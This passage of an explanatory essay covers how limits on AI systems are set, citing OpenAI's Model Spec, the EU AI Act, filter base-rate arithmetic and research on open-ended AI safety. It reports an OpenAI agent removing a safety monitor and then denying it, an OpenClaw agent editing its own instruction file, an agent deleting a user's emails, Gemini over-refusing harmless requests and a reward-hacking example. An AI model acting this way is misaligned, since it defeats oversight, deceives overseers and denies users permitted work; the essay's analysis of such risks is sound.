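The drawback is that the ban would not cover a different kind of harmful picture until lawmakers added it. The original AI Act of 2024 did not include this ban, and lawmakers added it later by amendment. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so legal limits can also change after lawmakers set them.

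### How OpenAI divides the decisions

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines prohibitions with principles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

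In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority:

- Root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophic harm.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from the company that builds an application on the model.
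- User: requests from the person using it.
- Guideline: defaults that can give way to context, even if nobody mentions them.

The lowest level gives creative work much of its freedom. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. In the lighthouse app, a developer's explicit ban on swearing would outrank a parent's request for a pirate, so the model would have to play the pirate without swearing.

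OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the hierarchy and the gravest prohibitions stayed essentially the same. OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, but it kept some stronger defaults. For example, the model should approach questions objectively, and it may take a side if a user asks, but not on a guess about what the user would like to hear.

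According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the main reason for the change is that as models become more capable and their actions have larger consequences, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new text adds that a model that follows instructions too literally fails where its abilities matter most, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". Creative work usually involves such cases.

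The text also limits this judgement. A model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants would replace that person's judgement with its own. It may point out something the person has overlooked, but the decision is still theirs. If a parent asks for a sad ending, the model could mention that the child might be upset, but it should not quietly write a happy one.

### What fewer rules cost

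The 2025 version gave a reason for keeping detailed defaults. A model could in theory work out from general principles whether, say, a request for code also calls for an explanation, but OpenAI thought it impractical to do this every time and said it would make the model's behaviour less predictable. Retiring the style rules therefore gives up some predictability in return for a better fit with each request. How much predictability is given up depends on how well newer models infer what people want.

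Fewer style rules will not necessarily bring more variety, since the models that kept describing time as a river did so without a rule requiring it.

Principles also need examples that show how to apply them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or a reader what to do in hard cases. He also objects that OpenAI trimmed passages on curiosity and love of humanity as if they were matters of style. Even so, he considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

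Models also do not always follow the limits written for them. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The study *SpecEval* (2025) likewise reports significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) advises businesses that they can find out how closely OpenAI's models comply only by using them.

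Outsiders have little say in setting these limits. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, but it alone decides what to do with the answers. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for companies that write model specs, and offered some along with eight open problems.

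### One limit too tight and one too loose

In February 2024, Google switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that the model had become much more cautious than its developers intended and refused some harmless requests. The developers had also tuned it to show a varied range of people, which was a reasonable aim, but they had not considered requests where a range was plainly wrong.

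OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer, provides an example of a limit that was too loose. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one such agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. The agent should not have had permission to edit that file unsupervised, but some OpenClaw add-ons grant this permission so that the agent can improve itself.

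Users notice a refusal at once and can complain. They are less likely to notice a limit that is too loose, or a filter that silently replaces a good story with a tamer one.

### Filtering for something rare

Developers often enforce a limit with a filter that examines each finished output. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the filter catches 99% of violations but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of a million outputs:

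| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent works | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Although the filter is right 99% of the time, fewer than 1% of the works it blocks are violations, because innocent works are far more common. For half the blocked works to be violations, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 1 innocent work in 10,000.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on what it prevents. It blocks 101 innocent works for each violation it stops, so it does more good than harm only if releasing a violation is more than 101 times as bad as blocking an innocent work. Most people would accept that ratio to stop sexual images of children, but few would accept it to stop mild swearing in stories for adults.

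People could review the blocked works and release the innocent ones. Reviewing all 10,098 at a minute each would take about 168 hours. A developer could also use the filter only where violations are common. If 90 of the 100 violations came from 10,000 requests for horror stories, filtering only those requests would catch about 89 violations and block about 99 innocent works. About 11 violations would get through instead of 1, but roughly 9,900 more innocent works would reach readers.

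That solution requires knowing where violations tend to occur, which is harder when the outputs are new. A filter that learned from past cases may also err more often on unusual work, because it has seen little like it. Suppose 2% of the innocent works are of unfamiliar kinds and the filter wrongly blocks a fifth of them. Its overall error rate would still be 1% if it wrongly blocked about 0.6% of the familiar works. An unfamiliar work would then be about 33 times as likely to be blocked by mistake. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, so a specification for a creative system should limit the error rate for unfamiliar works separately.

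### When the system keeps inventing

Limits for a story-writing model that doesn't change need to cover only what that model can write. Researchers also build systems that keep producing new kinds of output for as long as they run. This approach, which they call open-ended search, is based on biological evolution, and some researchers hope to use it to invent new learning algorithms.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can diverge in such a system:

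- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not harming anyone.
- The explicit incentives are what the search process actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but it can still go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt over and over. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is less direct because it is a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions.

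Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating evolution as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, has no obvious connection with that objective, yet evolution produced human beings. The agent incentives of humans differ from both. Hunger once helped people survive, but it can lead to obesity where food is plentiful, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

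The divergence has also had results that people value. Humans can reason about their desires and pursue creativity, justice or love. Much of this would disappear if they cared only about having as many descendants as possible. The designer of an open-ended system may therefore want its agents to go beyond their explicit incentives, while much work on AI safety tries to prevent such divergence. This is one reason Ecoffet and colleagues see control and creativity in tension. But the example doesn't prove that divergence is usually good, because the people who approve of the outcome are products of it.

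Limits are also hard to fix in advance because small changes at the start of an open-ended search can have large effects later. Biologists still disagree about whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again, and the evidence is mixed. If outcomes recur, a designer might learn to steer towards the good ones.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and who they can tell about it, which would probably slow progress severely. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know which arrangement in between would give the most benefit for the least risk.

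### The case for open-ended systems

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that such systems are necessary. They think training on ever larger collections of existing text will not be enough to produce an AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Such an AI would have to create new knowledge, test it against evidence and correct it. They also expect open-ended discovery to help people manage the risks of powerful AI, just as societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people.

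Their definition of open-endedness depends on an observer who tries to predict the system's outputs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

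Suppose an editor has read 100 lighthouse stories and can predict the 500th with an average error of 6. The stories are novel if this editor would predict some later story with an error above 6. They are learnable if the editor would predict the 500th story better after reading 400 stories, with an error of perhaps 4. A television showing random noise eventually stops being novel, because the observer learns all they can about the noise. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows isn't learnable.

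The two conditions help explain why limits need revising. If the editor listed forbidden content after 100 stories and never changed the list, it would rest on predictions that fit some later stories less and less well. Revising it after 400 stories would help, because the editor could then predict later stories better. But the definition doesn't guarantee that an error of 4 is small enough for the editor to foresee a dangerous story.

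The choice of observer matters too. Aircraft designs that are new and instructive to an engineering student would be incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to a far more advanced alien. An AI with a better memory than ours might keep learning from outputs that people could no longer follow. Hughes and colleagues therefore give human observers priority for safety. This means a system should not count as under control merely because another AI can predict it.

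### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition but argue that researchers must address the risks of open-ended AI before large-scale deployment or, in one passage, before further development. Testing the system at release is not enough, because it will later do things it did not do during the test. Changes in the system and its surroundings can also make earlier limits ineffective, so the system needs "continually updated guidance". Testing each part separately is also insufficient, because agents that behave well alone may cause harm together.

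They express the problem as a formula. Let h(A) be the harm that output A would do and M_t what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and an output is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails over time when one output is within the limit but a later one exceeds it. For example, if ε is 1% and an editor puts the chance of a harmful story at 0.4% next week and 3% next year, the editor can approve next week's stories but not next year's.

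This formula describes a danger the observer can already foresee, because both estimates use the knowledge available at time t. The situation is worse if the editor also estimates next year's risk at 0.4% and is wrong, because the formula would then give the editor no reason to stop.

Sheth and colleagues also describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but when the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened it and the instruction was lost. The user could not stop the agent remotely. Fully open-ended agents are not yet in wide use, so Sheth and colleagues offer such incidents as early signs of what those systems might do.

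### A conflict of principle or of method?

Better engineering could have prevented the email incident. The mail program could have required the user's confirmation for every deletion, whatever the agent remembered. The agent that rewrote its own instructions could have been allowed to read the file but not change it, though this would also have prevented any useful changes. These failures came from present methods and don't show that inventive systems are impossible to control.

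Novelty can also continue within fixed limits. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. It did this without any change to the rules of Go. Similarly, a system that publishes only proofs accepted by a sound checker can keep producing new proofs without any change to the checker. The output of both systems is unpredictable, but setting their limits doesn't require predicting it.

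Some open-ended systems also stop producing surprises. AdA, an agent that practised on a stock of 25 billion simulated tasks, became less novel after about a month because its tasks and its network were limited. Designers can study such a system until it levels off and then set limits for it with more confidence.

The conflict is one of principle only when the system keeps producing new kinds of output, some of them could do harm of a kind nobody has described, and no checker can recognise that harm. An observer who stops learning will then fall behind, by the definition of novelty, so no list written in advance can be complete. A general principle might still cover the new case, but somebody would have to notice that it applied.

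Even then, a developer can control when outputs leave the system. The lighthouse app could hold back any unfamiliar kind of story until an editor had read it. This works only if the app can detect what is unfamiliar and the editor can recognise the harm. Those conditions are more realistic for a children's story than for a new learning algorithm whose effects take months to appear. Review also takes time. If the system produces ten new kinds of story a day and the editors can review four, 180 kinds will be waiting after a month, and the developer will have to hire more editors, slow the system down or release kinds that nobody has reviewed.
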